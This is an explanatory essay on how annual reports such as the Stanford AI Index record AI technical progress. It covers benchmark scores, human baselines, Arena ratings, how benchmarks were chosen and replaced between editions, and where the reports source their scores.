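# The Stanford AI Index and other annual reports as records of AI's technical progress

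## Annual reports on AI progress and the measures they use

In an annual report on AI progress, researchers, investors or officials gather recent evidence of what artificial intelligence systems can do and explain it to people outside the field. Much of that evidence consists of test results. Companies publish scores when they release a model, academics publish new tests, and websites keep running tables of the best performers. Each report charts a selection of this evidence and summarizes the charts in a page or two of main findings.

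Few readers of those findings will ever read a benchmark paper, and most would get little from one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, benchmark results alone are unclear to non-experts, and even AI researchers are unsure how a score relates to what a system can do in real situations. Trust is also a problem, because organisations with a stake in the technology's success produce much of the data, as Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Readers therefore want someone else to sort through it. Governments have a similar motive for publishing. In its press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government promises "hard numbers" for a debate that speculation has often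 driven.

Other writers also summarise these reports, as the United Nations University does for its own audience in *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*. A test score reaches readers of that page after someone has run the test, the Stanford team has collected the score, and the university has summarised the collection. A date or a unit can be lost at any of these steps.

### Five reports

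The AI Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and first appeared in 2017. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now publishes it for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the public, and released the ninth edition in April 2026. The chapter on technical performance consists mostly of scores that other people produced.

The *State of AI Report* has appeared every year since 2018 and is edited by Nathan Benaich, founder of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital. The report's website dates the ninth edition to 8 October 2026 and lists practitioners, policymakers and the public as its readers. The editor selects the evidence, and Benaich (2026) writes in *State of AI Report 2026* that much of the work goes into deciding what deserves attention. He also invests in AI companies, and the essay that launched the 2026 edition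 discusses several of them by name and discloses the investments.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators for policymakers on 3 June 2025. Experts rate AI on five-level scales for nine human abilities, such as language and vision, using test results where available and their own judgement otherwise.

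Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews existing research for policymakers. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, guided *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which makes no specific policy recommendations.

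The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, bases its Frontier AI Trends Report mainly on its own tests of advanced models. The first and so far only edition, published on 18 December 2025, sums up two years of work on more than 30 systems. A UK government factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), describes the report as a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers.

Only the AI Index and the State of AI Report have a long run of editions. The five reports also share some people and sources. Nestor Maslej of Stanford is a researcher on the AI Index and a core writer of the International AI Safety Report. Staff of the UK institute help run the Safety Report's secretariat, and Bengio and colleagues took some of their scenarios for the future from OECD research. Agreement between two of these reports may therefore come from a single source.

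### The measures, on an invented benchmark

Suppose that researchers write 200 questions about reading railway timetables, each with one correct answer. A model's benchmark score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The researchers also give the questions to twenty station staff, who average 160 correct answers, or 80%. That figure is the human baseline, the score of a stated group of people used as a reference point. The best models' scores over three years are as follows.

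| | Correct answers | Benchmark score | Percentage of human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first year | 96 of 200 | 48% | 60% |
| Model B, second year | 152 of 200 | 76% | 95% |
| Model C, third year | 168 of 200 | 84% | 105% |
| Station staff | 160 of 200 | 80% | 100% |

The last column is the model's score divided by the human baseline, times 100. For model B, that is 76 / 80 × 100 = 95. The AI Index uses this scale for its main chart of progress, which puts eleven benchmarks on one axis. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) explains that a value of 105% means a model performs 5% better than the human baseline. A model above 100% can still make errors. Model C, at 105%, fails 32 of the 200 questions.

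The best score rose from 48% in the first year to 76% in the second. That is a rise of 28 percentage points, or 58% relative to the first year's score, or 35 points on the human-baseline scale. All three figures are correct, so a writer can choose the one that makes the rise look larger or smaller.

The choice of people matters as much as the arithmetic. If the researchers had tested ordinary passengers, who might average 60%, the same model B would have scored 127% of the human baseline instead of 95%. Real baselines can be even lower, including for experts on questions meant to be hard. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives baselines of 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry for people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience. It also says that models now exceed the expert baseline by up to 60%. That figure is a proportion of the baseline, so it puts the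 best biology score at about 61% (1.6 × 38 = 60.8), rather than the 98% that a gain of 60 percentage points would give. The institute's chart supports this reading because it places early models at −0.4 relative to the biology experts, and a score 40 percentage points below 38% would be negative.

A few years later, three companies' models answer 192, 193 and 194 of the timetable questions correctly. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that top scores are so high that it no longer separates the models. Their scores are only one question apart, so a new set of 200 similar questions, or a mistake or two in the answer key, could easily reverse their order. On a chart, the line of best scores is now flat because the test has no harder questions, so it doesn't show that AI progress has stopped.

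A rating avoids this ceiling because it has no maximum score. The best-known one comes from the Arena, a public website, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The Arena turns the votes into numbers of the kind that chess federations use for players, often called Elo ratings. If one model's rating is higher than another's by *d* points, then

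expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win, ignoring ties. When the ratings are equal, *d* is 0, the power of ten is 1, and the formula gives one half. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| Rating difference *d* | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
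| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, OpenAI's best model had a rating of 1,322 in early 2023 and Google's had 1,117. By the rating formula, that 205-point gap means OpenAI's model would win about 76 votes in 100. In March 2026, the best models of the top four companies were rated between 1,481 and 1,503. At that 22-point gap, the highest-rated of the four would win about 53 votes in 100 against the lowest. The votes record which answer people preferred, which may not be the correct one.

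The formula uses only the difference *d*, so the Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing any prediction. A percentage of a rating therefore has no meaning. A model rated 1,240 is 3.3% ahead of one rated 1,200, but subtracting 1,000 from both ratings raises the lead to 20%, while the expected win rate stays at 56%. The AI Index nevertheless converts rating gaps into percentages. Its 2026 edition gives the lead of the best closed-weight model over the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download) as 3.3% in the chapter's highlights and 3.4% in the text. Both figures fit a gap of 49 points, divided once by the higher rating and once by the lower. The expected win rate, about 57%, would have been more useful.

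### What a good record of progress needs

Statistical offices faced these difficulties long before anyone evaluated chatbots. Their codes of practice suggest four tests that also work well for AI reports.

A record of progress should measure the same thing over time. European official statistics must be consistent over time and comparable between countries, a rule that Insee, the French statistical office, sets out in *Principle 14*. This is hard in AI because benchmarks become saturated. Benaich observes that models now approach the maximum score within months on benchmarks intended to challenge them for years. The AI Index has responded by changing its list of benchmarks, while the OECD ties its levels to human abilities, which it expects to stay relatively fixed. Even a benchmark that stays in use may measure something different if testers change the set-up. Benaich cites a controlled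 study of one model, GLM-5.1, on 100 programming tasks, in which changing the tools, context and feedback raised its success rate from 52.5% to 65.5%. A chart that mixed the two set-ups would show a gain of 13 percentage points even though the model had not changed.

Readers need to know the source and date of every number. The European code, as summarised by the Liechtenstein National Administration, requires statistics to come with "supporting metadata and guidance", meaning information about where they come from and how to read them. The source of an AI score matters because a company-reported score, one that the model's developer publishes, may be higher than the model achieves in independent tests. Stanford HAI notes cases where this happened. The date matters because rankings change quickly, so reports can name different leaders and each be right for its date. Anthropic led the Arena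 when the AI Index team exported the ratings in March 2026, and by October Benaich had Google in the lead. A report's data cut-off, the date after which it takes in no new results, can be well before publication. The OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024, seven months before it released them.

Annual AI reports should make their revisions visible. Defra, the British environment department, promises to be open about any change to its published statistics and to give users easy access to the details. UK government guidance on statistical publications separates scheduled revisions, which usually add data that arrived late, from unscheduled corrections, which fix errors. AI reports need both, because the maintainers of a benchmark may remove faulty questions after a score is published, and an Arena rating can shift as new votes come in. Readers who find different scores for the same model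 in two editions need to be able to tell whether the testers ran it again, the scoring changed, or the earlier figure was a mistake.

Summaries should keep the unit of measurement. A number in a report's summary or list of main findings reaches far more people than the chart behind it, usually without its footnote. The UK Statistics Authority's *Summary of key changes* to its code stresses that producers should communicate the quality of their statistics prominently and summarise the uncertainty. For AI scores, the unit is more basic than either. If a summary of the timetable benchmark shortens "95% of the human baseline" to "95%", readers will believe that model B answered 190 questions correctly, when it answered 152. Some published summaries also leave the unit unclear. A "scaffold" is software around a model that lets it use tools and split up its work. The AI Security Institute writes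 that in late 2024 scaffolds brought "an almost 40% increase in average success rate" on a programming benchmark. If the model had solved 30% of the tasks without a scaffold, that could mean that it now solved about 42% of them, or about 70%.

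## How the AI Index has chosen and replaced benchmarks since 2017

The AI Index began as a project of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford program that periodically studies how AI affects people and society. Eric Horvitz, a Stanford alumnus working at Microsoft, and Mary Horvitz defined and endowed AI100 three years before the Index appeared, according to Stanford News (2017). In a comment in the first edition, AI Index (2017), Eric Horvitz traces the idea of an index to discussions in AI100's standing committee in 2015. AI100 provided the seed money, and Google, Microsoft and ByteDance added start-up funds. A four-person steering committee led by Yoav Shoham of Stanford published the first edition in November 2017.

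Since then the team has published an edition every year except 2020. The third edition came out in December 2019 and the fourth in March 2021. Between the two, the team asked more than 140 readers what to change, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). It also published *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), which describes the measurement problems that experts had discussed at a 2019 conference. Technical performance was one of the main areas that readers wanted improved. The chapter on it grew from 8 pages in 2017 to 24 in 2019, 39 in 2021 and more than 50 in 2026.

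### How long a benchmark lasts

The first technical chapter had one page on each of eight measures. Two tested vision: ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, and Visual Question Answering (VQA), in which a system answers open-ended questions about a picture. Four tested language: parsing sentences, translating news between English and German, finding answers in a text (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD) and transcribing telephone calls. The last two covered programs that prove theorems and programs that solve large logic puzzles known as SAT problems.

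In the appendix, the editors already doubted that these tests would last. The ImageNet contest had just ended, so they expected to need new benchmarks. The Index was still charting VQA 1.0, which its makers had replaced soon after releasing it. SQuAD scores had risen so fast since June 2016 that the editors could not tell how long people would care about them. They also worried that speech systems were too closely fitted to one old set of phone calls. Translation scores were hard to compare between years because the contest organisers supply new texts each year. The best scores fell in 2017, although the editors thought it unlikely that machine translation had become worse.

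The second edition, AI Index (2018), named refreshing the previous year's metrics as one of its two objectives. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) had sections on eleven benchmarks, including only three of the original eight: ImageNet, VQA and SQuAD. It still covered machine translation, but used a test of commercial translation services instead of the news contest. Parsing, speech recognition, theorem proving and SAT solving no longer had sections.

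Language benchmarks were becoming obsolete fastest. Researchers released GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, in May 2018, and by June 2019 AI systems had overtaken non-expert humans on it. By then its creators had produced a harder successor, SuperGLUE. Within five months a Google model scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, about one point below the human baseline. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to the original set, the best score rose from 62 to 90 in thirteen months. Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University built GLUE and SuperGLUE, told the editors that the field was solving challenge tasks about as fast as it could invent them. He added that nobody had solved language understanding "in any satisfying way".

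By 2021 the editors saw that scores on some of the largest vision benchmarks were starting to flatten too, and they called for harder tests. The 2021 edition also brought back theorem proving and SAT solving, with a new kind of metric that still works when the set of problems changes from year to year.

The table tracks twelve benchmarks through the 2017, 2019, 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions. "By" means that a benchmark was in that edition but may have been added earlier. "Overview chart" refers to the chart near the start of recent chapters that compares AI with human baselines.

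| Benchmark | Task | Entered | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Label photographs, using 1,000 categories | 2017 | On the overview chart only by 2025 |
| SQuAD | Find answers in Wikipedia passages | 2017 | Version 2.0 joined it in 2019; on the overview chart only by 2025 |
| VQA | Answer open questions about images | 2017 | The team still analysed it in 2023; on the overview chart only by 2025 |
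| SuperGLUE | Mixed language-understanding tasks | 2019 | Successor to GLUE; on the overview chart only by 2025 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | By 2025 | Its section in 2026 charts MMLU-Pro instead |
| MMLU-Pro | Over 12,000 harder questions with ten options each | By 2026 | In use |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | By 2025 | Lost its section in 2026; on the overview chart only |
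| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | By 2025 | In use |
| SWE-bench | Repair real faults in software | By 2025 | In use; joined the overview chart in 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,700 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects | 2025 | In use |
| FrontierMath | Original problems that can take mathematicians days | 2025 | The 2026 chart covers only the hardest tier |
| OSWorld | 369 tasks on a real computer desktop | 2026 | In use |

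None of the eleven benchmarks of 2019 has its own section in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), though four of them (ImageNet, VQA, SQuAD and SuperGLUE) still appear as lines on the overview chart. The contents pages of the 2025 technical chapter list 28 benchmarks, 15 of which appear again in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Editions | Benchmarks in the earlier edition | Still with a section in the later one |
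|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | 8 | 3 |
| 2019 to 2025 | 11 | 0 |
| 2025 to 2026 | 28 | 15 |

Only the last row compares consecutive editions. If 54% of benchmarks kept their sections each year, as in that row, about one in twelve would still have a section after four years (0.54⁴ ≈ 0.085). Readers will therefore rarely find a long series in the body of the chapter.

Even the figure of 15 is too high, because a benchmark can keep its name while the measurement changes. MMLU and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, continue in harder versions. The 2025 edition reported that AI systems solved 2% of FrontierMath problems, while the 2026 chart shows 31.3% for the hardest tier alone. Agent tasks now make up 40% of the score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use outside software. Earlier versions concentrated on single requests. On MMMU, a set of college-level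 questions with diagrams and charts, the human reference score rose from 82.6% in the 2025 edition to 88.6% in the 2026 edition, which uses the best human expert. The leading model in 2026 scored 88.2%, 5.6 percentage points above the first reference and 0.4 below the second.

### What the editors left out in 2023

The fullest public account of how the team selects benchmarks is an interview with steering committee member Vanessa Parli in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). For the 2023 edition, the team analysed some 50 benchmarks in vision, language, speech and other areas, checking whether researchers had beaten the previous year's best score on each. Parli saw minimal progress on most of them, "to the point we decided not to include some in the report". The published report included just over 20.

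Parli cites ImageNet as a benchmark where scores had plateaued. The best system labelled 91% of images correctly in 2021, and the record rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2022. The interview does not list the roughly 30 omitted benchmarks, and Parli attributes only some of the omissions to flat scores.

Leaving out flat series changes the impression readers get from the remaining charts, and adding new tests with low scores changes it further. In an invented example, the editors track benchmarks P to T in the first year. Before the second edition, they drop P and Q, whose scores have barely moved, and add U and V, new tests on which models started near zero.

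| Benchmark | First-year score | Second-year score | Gain in percentage points | In the second edition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96% | 97% | 1 | Dropped |
| Q | 91% | 92% | 1 | Dropped |
| R | 85% | 88% | 3 | Kept |
| S | 60% | 75% | 15 | Kept |
| T | 40% | 60% | 20 | Kept |
| U | 8% | 40% | 32 | Added |
| V | 5% | 35% | 30 | Added |

Over the fixed list P to T, the average gain is (1 + 1 + 3 + 15 + 20) / 5 = 8 percentage points. The second edition prints R to V, where the average is (3 + 15 + 20 + 32 + 30) / 5 = 20 points. The models are the same in both calculations. Dropping P and Q raises the average from 8 to 12.7, and adding U and V raises it to 20.

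The average score moves in the opposite direction. It was 74.4% in the first edition. It would have risen to 82.4% on the same five tests, but it is 59.6% on the second edition's list. A reader who compares the two editions could conclude that AI is improving very fast and also that it still fails a large share of its tests, and both impressions are partly due to the change of list. The change matters as much for people who quote the Index to play down what AI can do as for people who quote it to show a surge.

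The first edition left out common-sense reasoning because performance is hard to measure where systems have made little progress, and dialogue and planning because those areas had no standard benchmarks. It warned that it "may present an overly optimistic picture", because researchers tend to track a task consistently once systems get better at it. Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, who commented on that edition, compared the danger to looking for lost keys under the streetlight. The 2019 edition still asked how to measure tasks on which AI was making no progress. It did include one such case, the Omniglot Challenge, which tests how well a system learns a new concept from very few examples. Systems had improved on one of its five tasks and much less on the other four.

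The omissions of 2017 and 2023 have different consequences. If a chapter leaves out common-sense reasoning because systems cannot yet do it, readers don't learn about that weakness. Leaving out a photograph-labelling test with a record of 91% hides very little about what AI cannot do, but it removes a slowly improving series from the charts.

### Why drop a saturated test?

The editors can fairly answer the charge of selective printing by pointing out that a saturated test no longer measures progress. In the example, benchmark P stood at 96% in the first year, so it could gain at most 4 points however much the models improved. Its 1-point gain is almost no evidence of how much they did improve, and averaging it with the others makes progress look slower than it was.

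This reply needs evidence that the line is flat because scores have reached the test's ceiling. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) lists three possible causes of a flat line: the technology may have stalled, researchers may have lost interest in the test, or scores may have reached the test's limit. Only the last makes a benchmark uninformative about current models. If the technology has stalled, the flat line is an important finding, and if researchers have lost interest, nobody knows what current systems would score until someone tests them.

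The level at which scores flatten does not show which cause applies. The AI Index editors explained in 2019 that VQA scores can approach their limit well below 100%, because people disagree about the answers, phrase them differently and misspell them. According to Parli, the best model had reached 84.3%, against a human baseline of about 80%. A similar score on a test with an accurate answer key could leave plenty of room for improvement. An editor who cuts benchmarks because scores have barely moved will cut them in all three cases.

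The reply also addresses only part of the distortion. If P and Q are saturated, it is fair to remove them from the comparison, and the average gain over the remaining old tests is 12.7 points. The rise from 12.7 to 20 comes entirely from adding U and V. Adding new tests needs a different justification, which is that they measure abilities no earlier benchmark measured. That is a good reason to include them, but their first-year gains still aren't comparable with those of older tests.

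Researchers who try to follow a fixed list of benchmarks for many years run into missing data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) assembles scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks between February 2019 and December 2025, but only 42% of the cells in its table have a score. Coverage is 77% for MMLU and 21% for SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench whose problems people have checked. The paper calls the result a "moving battery" because the set of informative tests keeps changing. It also fits a curve to the scores on GPQA Diamond, the subset of GPQA in the AI Index, and the curve levels off at 92%. The 2026 AI Index already reports 93%, so GPQA may soon be saturated too.

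Another remedy is to use every benchmark available. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) builds indices from the whole of Papers With Code, a public database of results with 8,858 usable combinations of task and dataset. Nobody has to pick favourites, but the arithmetic can still leave out the flat series. For the paper's equal-weighted index, the change on day *t* is

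Δ_t = (sum of all improvements on day *t*) / (number of benchmarks that improved on day *t*)

The index multiplies the factors (1 + Δ_t) over time. Each day's average improvement leaves out benchmarks that did not change. If one benchmark improves by 2% in a day and 999 others do not change, the average is 2%, although over all 1,000 it would be 0.002%. Covering many benchmarks therefore does not by itself remove the selection effect.

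The 2017 edition's section on SAT solving uses a better method. Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown ran each of 69 solvers on the same 1,076 problems, using the same hardware. The solvers and problems came from competitions held since 2007, so the editors could compare solvers from different years directly. The equivalent for language models would be to run old models on new tests and new models on old ones. That costs money and requires the old models to remain available, but even a small sample would fill some of the gaps that make fixed lists of benchmarks hard to maintain.

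### The 2026 list

Between 2025 and 2026 the editors kept 15 benchmarks, dropped 13 and added 18. The table counts the benchmarks named in the contents pages of the two technical chapters.

| Area | Kept | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | MMLU (as MMLU-Pro), Arena, Berkeley Function Calling, MTEB | Arena-Hard-Auto, WildBench, MixEval | None |
| Image and video | MVBench, Arena: Vision | VCR | Video-MMMU, Video-Bench, VBench-2.0 |
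| Speech | None | Lip Reading Sentences 2 | None |
| Coding | SWE-bench | HumanEval, BigCodeBench, Arena: Coding | Terminal-Bench, Vibe Code Bench |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath | GSM8K, MATH, Arena: Math | MathArena |
| Reasoning and planning | MMMU, GPQA, ARC-AGI (as ARC-AGI-2), Humanity's Last Exam, PlanBench | None | None |
| Finance and law | None | None | TaxEval, MortgageTax, CorpFin, Finance Agent, CaseLaw, LegalBench |
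| Agents | GAIA | VisualAgentBench, RE-Bench | OSWorld, WebArena, MLE-bench, Cybench, τ-bench |
| Robotics | RLBench | None | BEHAVIOR-1K |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 18 |

Saturation explains several of the removals. In 2025, Stanford HAI had described GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a coding test, as saturated. On the MATH benchmark, the best system scored 7.9 points above the human baseline.

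The 2026 edition dropped BigCodeBench even though AI systems were still far below the human standard on it. In the 2025 edition they solved 35.5% of its coding tasks, against a human standard of 97%, and the editors presented it as one of the harder tests that researchers had turned to. The 2026 edition also dropped RE-Bench, which sets AI agents and human experts the same research-engineering tasks. This is odd because RE-Bench supported one of the 2025 chapter's main findings, that agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, while the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Readers of the 2026 edition would want to know whether the experts still lead. The editors' discussion of benchmarking gives no reason for dropping either test.

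The six new tests in finance and law come closest to ordinary office work. TaxEval has more than 1,500 expert-verified tax questions. In MortgageTax, models read figures from 1,258 tax certificates and compute the annual amount due. In CorpFin, they find and combine terms in credit agreements that can exceed 200 pages. Finance Agent has 537 questions of the kind a junior analyst would handle. CaseLaw uses recent court decisions from the United States and Canada, most of them too new to be in the models' training data. LegalBench covers six kinds of legal reasoning, such as spotting issues and applying rules to facts.

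These tests widen the chapter's scope, but some of them barely separate the leading models. On TaxEval, the top 15 models all score between 74% and 77.1%. They include a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the leader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out in 2026. If the questions are treated as a random sample of 1,500, a 75% score has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,500), or 1.1 percentage points, and a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. Most of the differences among the 15 are smaller than that. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation as the loss of reliable power to tell the best models apart, so a test can be saturated even if the top score is only 77%. LegalBench has a similar problem, with 15 models between 83% and 87.4%.

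The three new video benchmarks cover both understanding and generation. Video-MMMU tests whether models can pick out details from 300 educational videos, explain the ideas in them and apply those ideas to new cases. The best model scored 66%, below the human baseline of 74.4%. The other two benchmarks score videos that models generate. Video-Bench rates how good the videos look and how well they match the request, while VBench-2.0 also checks whether the people, objects and physics in them are plausible. No model in the VBench-2.0 chart scored above 67%.

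Agents are programs that carry out a task in several steps, for example by operating a website, and they now have six benchmarks in the chapter where they had three. Four of the five new ones come with a history of earlier scores, and the curves are steep:

| New agent benchmark | Task | Earlier best score | Best score in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Use desktop and web applications | About 12% | 66.3% |
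| WebArena | Complete long tasks on realistic websites | About 15% (2023) | 74.3% |
| MLE-bench | Compete in 75 machine-learning contests | About 17% (2024) | 64.4% |
| Cybench | Solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises | 15% (2024) | 93% |

All four curves begin in 2023 or 2024, yet none of these tests has a section in the 2025 edition. Readers of the Index therefore first saw Cybench after models had already solved most of it, and saw the 78-point gain all at once. The editors probably added these tests because agents had become important, and the scores rose for the same reason. That motive is reasonable, but it favours tests whose scores have just risen. Editors would be less likely to notice a test released in 2024 on which agents have since made no progress.

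Gains were more mixed on the tests that the editors kept. The best score rose from 87.7% in late 2024 to 93% on GPQA, and from 86.8% to 89.4% on RLBench, a test of simulated robot arms. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, scores rose from about 20% to 74.5% between January and September 2025. Because steep gains also occur on old tests, the selection effect explains only part of the rapid progress in the charts.

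The editors also added BEHAVIOR-1K, a test on which AI performs poorly. It consists of 1,000 household activities in simulated homes, which researchers chose by asking people what they would like a robot to do. The winning team in the 2025 challenge fully completed 12.4% of the tasks. The editors list this result among the chapter's main findings, which partly addresses the worry in 2017 that only successful areas would get a chart.

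### Is there a rule for inclusion?

The editions of 2017, 2019, 2025 and 2026 contain several remarks about selection, but none of them is a written rule for deciding whether a new benchmark qualifies. Mackworth asked for such a rule in the first edition, suggesting that the editors say more about their "criteria for including indices".

In 2017 the editors in practice required a task to have a standard benchmark and usable data. According to Stanford HAI's *2019 AI Index Report*, the team worked hard to avoid measurement bias and brought together over 150 experts to discuss it. In an interview for VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019), Shoham warned that systems that scored well on SQuAD did dramatically worse outside its narrow domain.

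The 2025 edition comes closer to giving a rule for the overview chart, saying that the team "selected one benchmark to represent each task". It doesn't explain how the team chose the tasks or decided between rival benchmarks for the same task. The Stanford HAI editors write in 2026 that the chart covers tasks "that can be structurally evaluated", but hundreds of unused benchmarks would also meet that condition. In the language section, they say the aim of moving to harder tests is to track "where models are improving". Selecting benchmarks on that basis would produce the same effect as in the worked example.

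The editors need some discretion, because including every benchmark that met a formal test would make the report far too long. Readers could still check the choices if each edition listed the benchmarks the team had analysed, with the last two scores for each and the reason for any omission. For 2023, the list would have had about 50 entries.

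## Where the AI Index gets its scores

According to Stanford HAI, the AI Index team takes benchmark scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company disclosures, which include papers, blog posts and product releases. The team assumes that the results companies report are accurate. The methods appendix of the full 2026 report adds almost nothing to this. Its one paragraph on the technical chapter repeats the same approach and is followed by a list of works cited. The appendix explains the patent data at much greater length, including the formula for estimating how long it takes a patent to receive its first citation.

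The rule doesn't cover cases where a benchmark's leaderboard, a model's developer and an outside tester report different scores for the same model. The editors also have reason to doubt their own assumption. Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, who chair the project, write in Stanford HAI's introduction to the report that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report". The practical case for the assumption is that Stanford would otherwise have to pay to run dozens of models on 33 benchmarks itself.

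### Who supplies the charts

The table sorts the 58 numbered figures in the 2026 technical chapter by the source printed under each one. One figure, on the length of text that models can accept, is counted under Epoch AI because the accompanying text links there.

| Supplier | Figures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own leaderboards or websites | 21 | ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench |
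| Vals AI, a company that tests models | 8 | MMMU, TaxEval, LegalBench |
| Single research papers | 8 | PlanBench, reading clocks |
| Arena | 5 | Ratings of the top US and Chinese models |
| Epoch AI, a research group | 4 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, OSWorld |
| The AI Index's own compilations | 3 | Overview chart, RLBench |
| Other | 9 | Robotaxi trips, crash reports |
| Total | 58 | |

Earlier editions drew on Papers With Code, a general database of published results, but none of the 58 figures now cites it. The team instead relies on about twenty separate benchmark websites, and each site's operators decide which models to list and how often to update.

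No benchmark chart cites a company's announcement of its own model either, so the assumption about company-reported scores mainly affects charts that use leaderboards that accept developers' results. The editors are more careful with company figures in the section on self-driving cars. They include a comparison of crash rates from Waymo, the robotaxi operator, and warn readers to view it "accordingly".

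A benchmark's leaderboard can also belong to an interested party. OpenAI hosts the leaderboard for MLE-bench, the set of machine-learning contests, in its public code repository. IMO-ProofBench tests mathematical proofs, and its paper's first author also co-wrote the Index's source for the Olympiad gold medal won by Google's Gemini Deep Think. Two versions of Gemini Deep Think rank second and third on the IMO-ProofBench chart. These connections don't show that any score is wrong, but a reader who sees only "Leaderboard" under a chart would not learn of them.

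Most footnotes link to the data, so readers can do some checking, but some of the sourcing is untidy. The chart for MTEB, a test of how well software captures the meaning of texts, has "English v2" in its title but links to version 1. The GAIA chart credits the GAIA leaderboard but links to a site at Princeton University. The source for WebArena is a Google spreadsheet.

Parts of the chapter depend on a single source. Vals AI provides all six finance and law charts, so it is the only source for one of the chapter's eleven main findings, that models score between 60% and 90% in professional domains. Three other findings rely on the Arena, whose rankings some researchers have questioned. These findings cover the convergence of the top companies, the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models, and the gap between the United States and China.

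The eight figures from single papers have a different weakness, because nobody updates a paper's results when new models come out. One of them charts ResponsibleRobotBench, which tests whether robots complete tasks safely around hazards such as fire and electricity. GPT-4o did best of the five models, with a safe success rate of 0.64. The editors conclude that even the top model failed on more than a third of the tasks, but their chart lists GPT-4o under 2024, so the conclusion may not hold for newer models.

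### Video-MMMU and the missing models

The leaderboard for one benchmark, *Video-MMMU*, led the editors to make a false statement about the state of the art. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) wrote or selected three questions for each of the benchmark's 300 educational videos: a "perception" question on the video's details, a "comprehension" question on its ideas and an "adaptation" question on a new case. For the human baseline, they recruited senior undergraduates, who could consult course materials and notes but not search the internet. The students averaged 74.4%, with 84.3% on perception and 60.3% on adaptation. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 65.8%.

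Stanford HAI took its chart from the project's leaderboard and concluded that no model had reached the human baseline "as of 2025". It names Keye-VL-1.5-8B as the best model, with 66%. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, published on 7 August 2025, lists four models above the baseline: GPT-5 (84.6%), o3 (83.3%), GPT-5 mini (82.5%) and o4-mini (79.4%). Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reports 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, which the Index's own charts date to November 2025. According to VentureBeat, Gemini 3 Pro's predecessor had scored 83.6%.

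At least six models had therefore passed the human baseline before the Index team collected its data. The best scored 87.6%, which is 118% of the 74.44% baseline, while the Index's figure of 66% is 89% of it. The editors accept product announcements as sources and assume they are accurate, so the statement is wrong by their own rule.

The chart shows how the error arose. It has 25 models, eight from 2025, but its newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A leaderboard contains only models that someone has tested or submitted. Once the leading companies' new models stop appearing on it, the top score can stay the same for a year even as those companies' models improve. The chart doesn't distinguish models that failed to reach the baseline from models that are missing. The editors could have accurately written that no *listed* model had reached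 it.

The company's test used a different set-up from the leaderboard's, which makes the scores harder to compare, but the difference is unlikely to explain a lead of almost 20 points. Models receive a video as a series of still frames. Hu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 frames per video and GPT-4o 50, while OpenAI allowed up to 256. For a video of average length, 506 seconds, OpenAI's maximum works out to one frame every 2 seconds, compared with one every 25 seconds for Claude. More frames probably help, but OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 scored only 60.9% in the company's test, about the same as GPT-4o's 61.2% in the original one.

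Companies may also get better results from their own models than outsiders do. Vals AI tested two of the same models on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, which makes it possible to estimate the difference.

| Model | MMMU score from OpenAI | MMMU score from Vals AI | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 2.7 |
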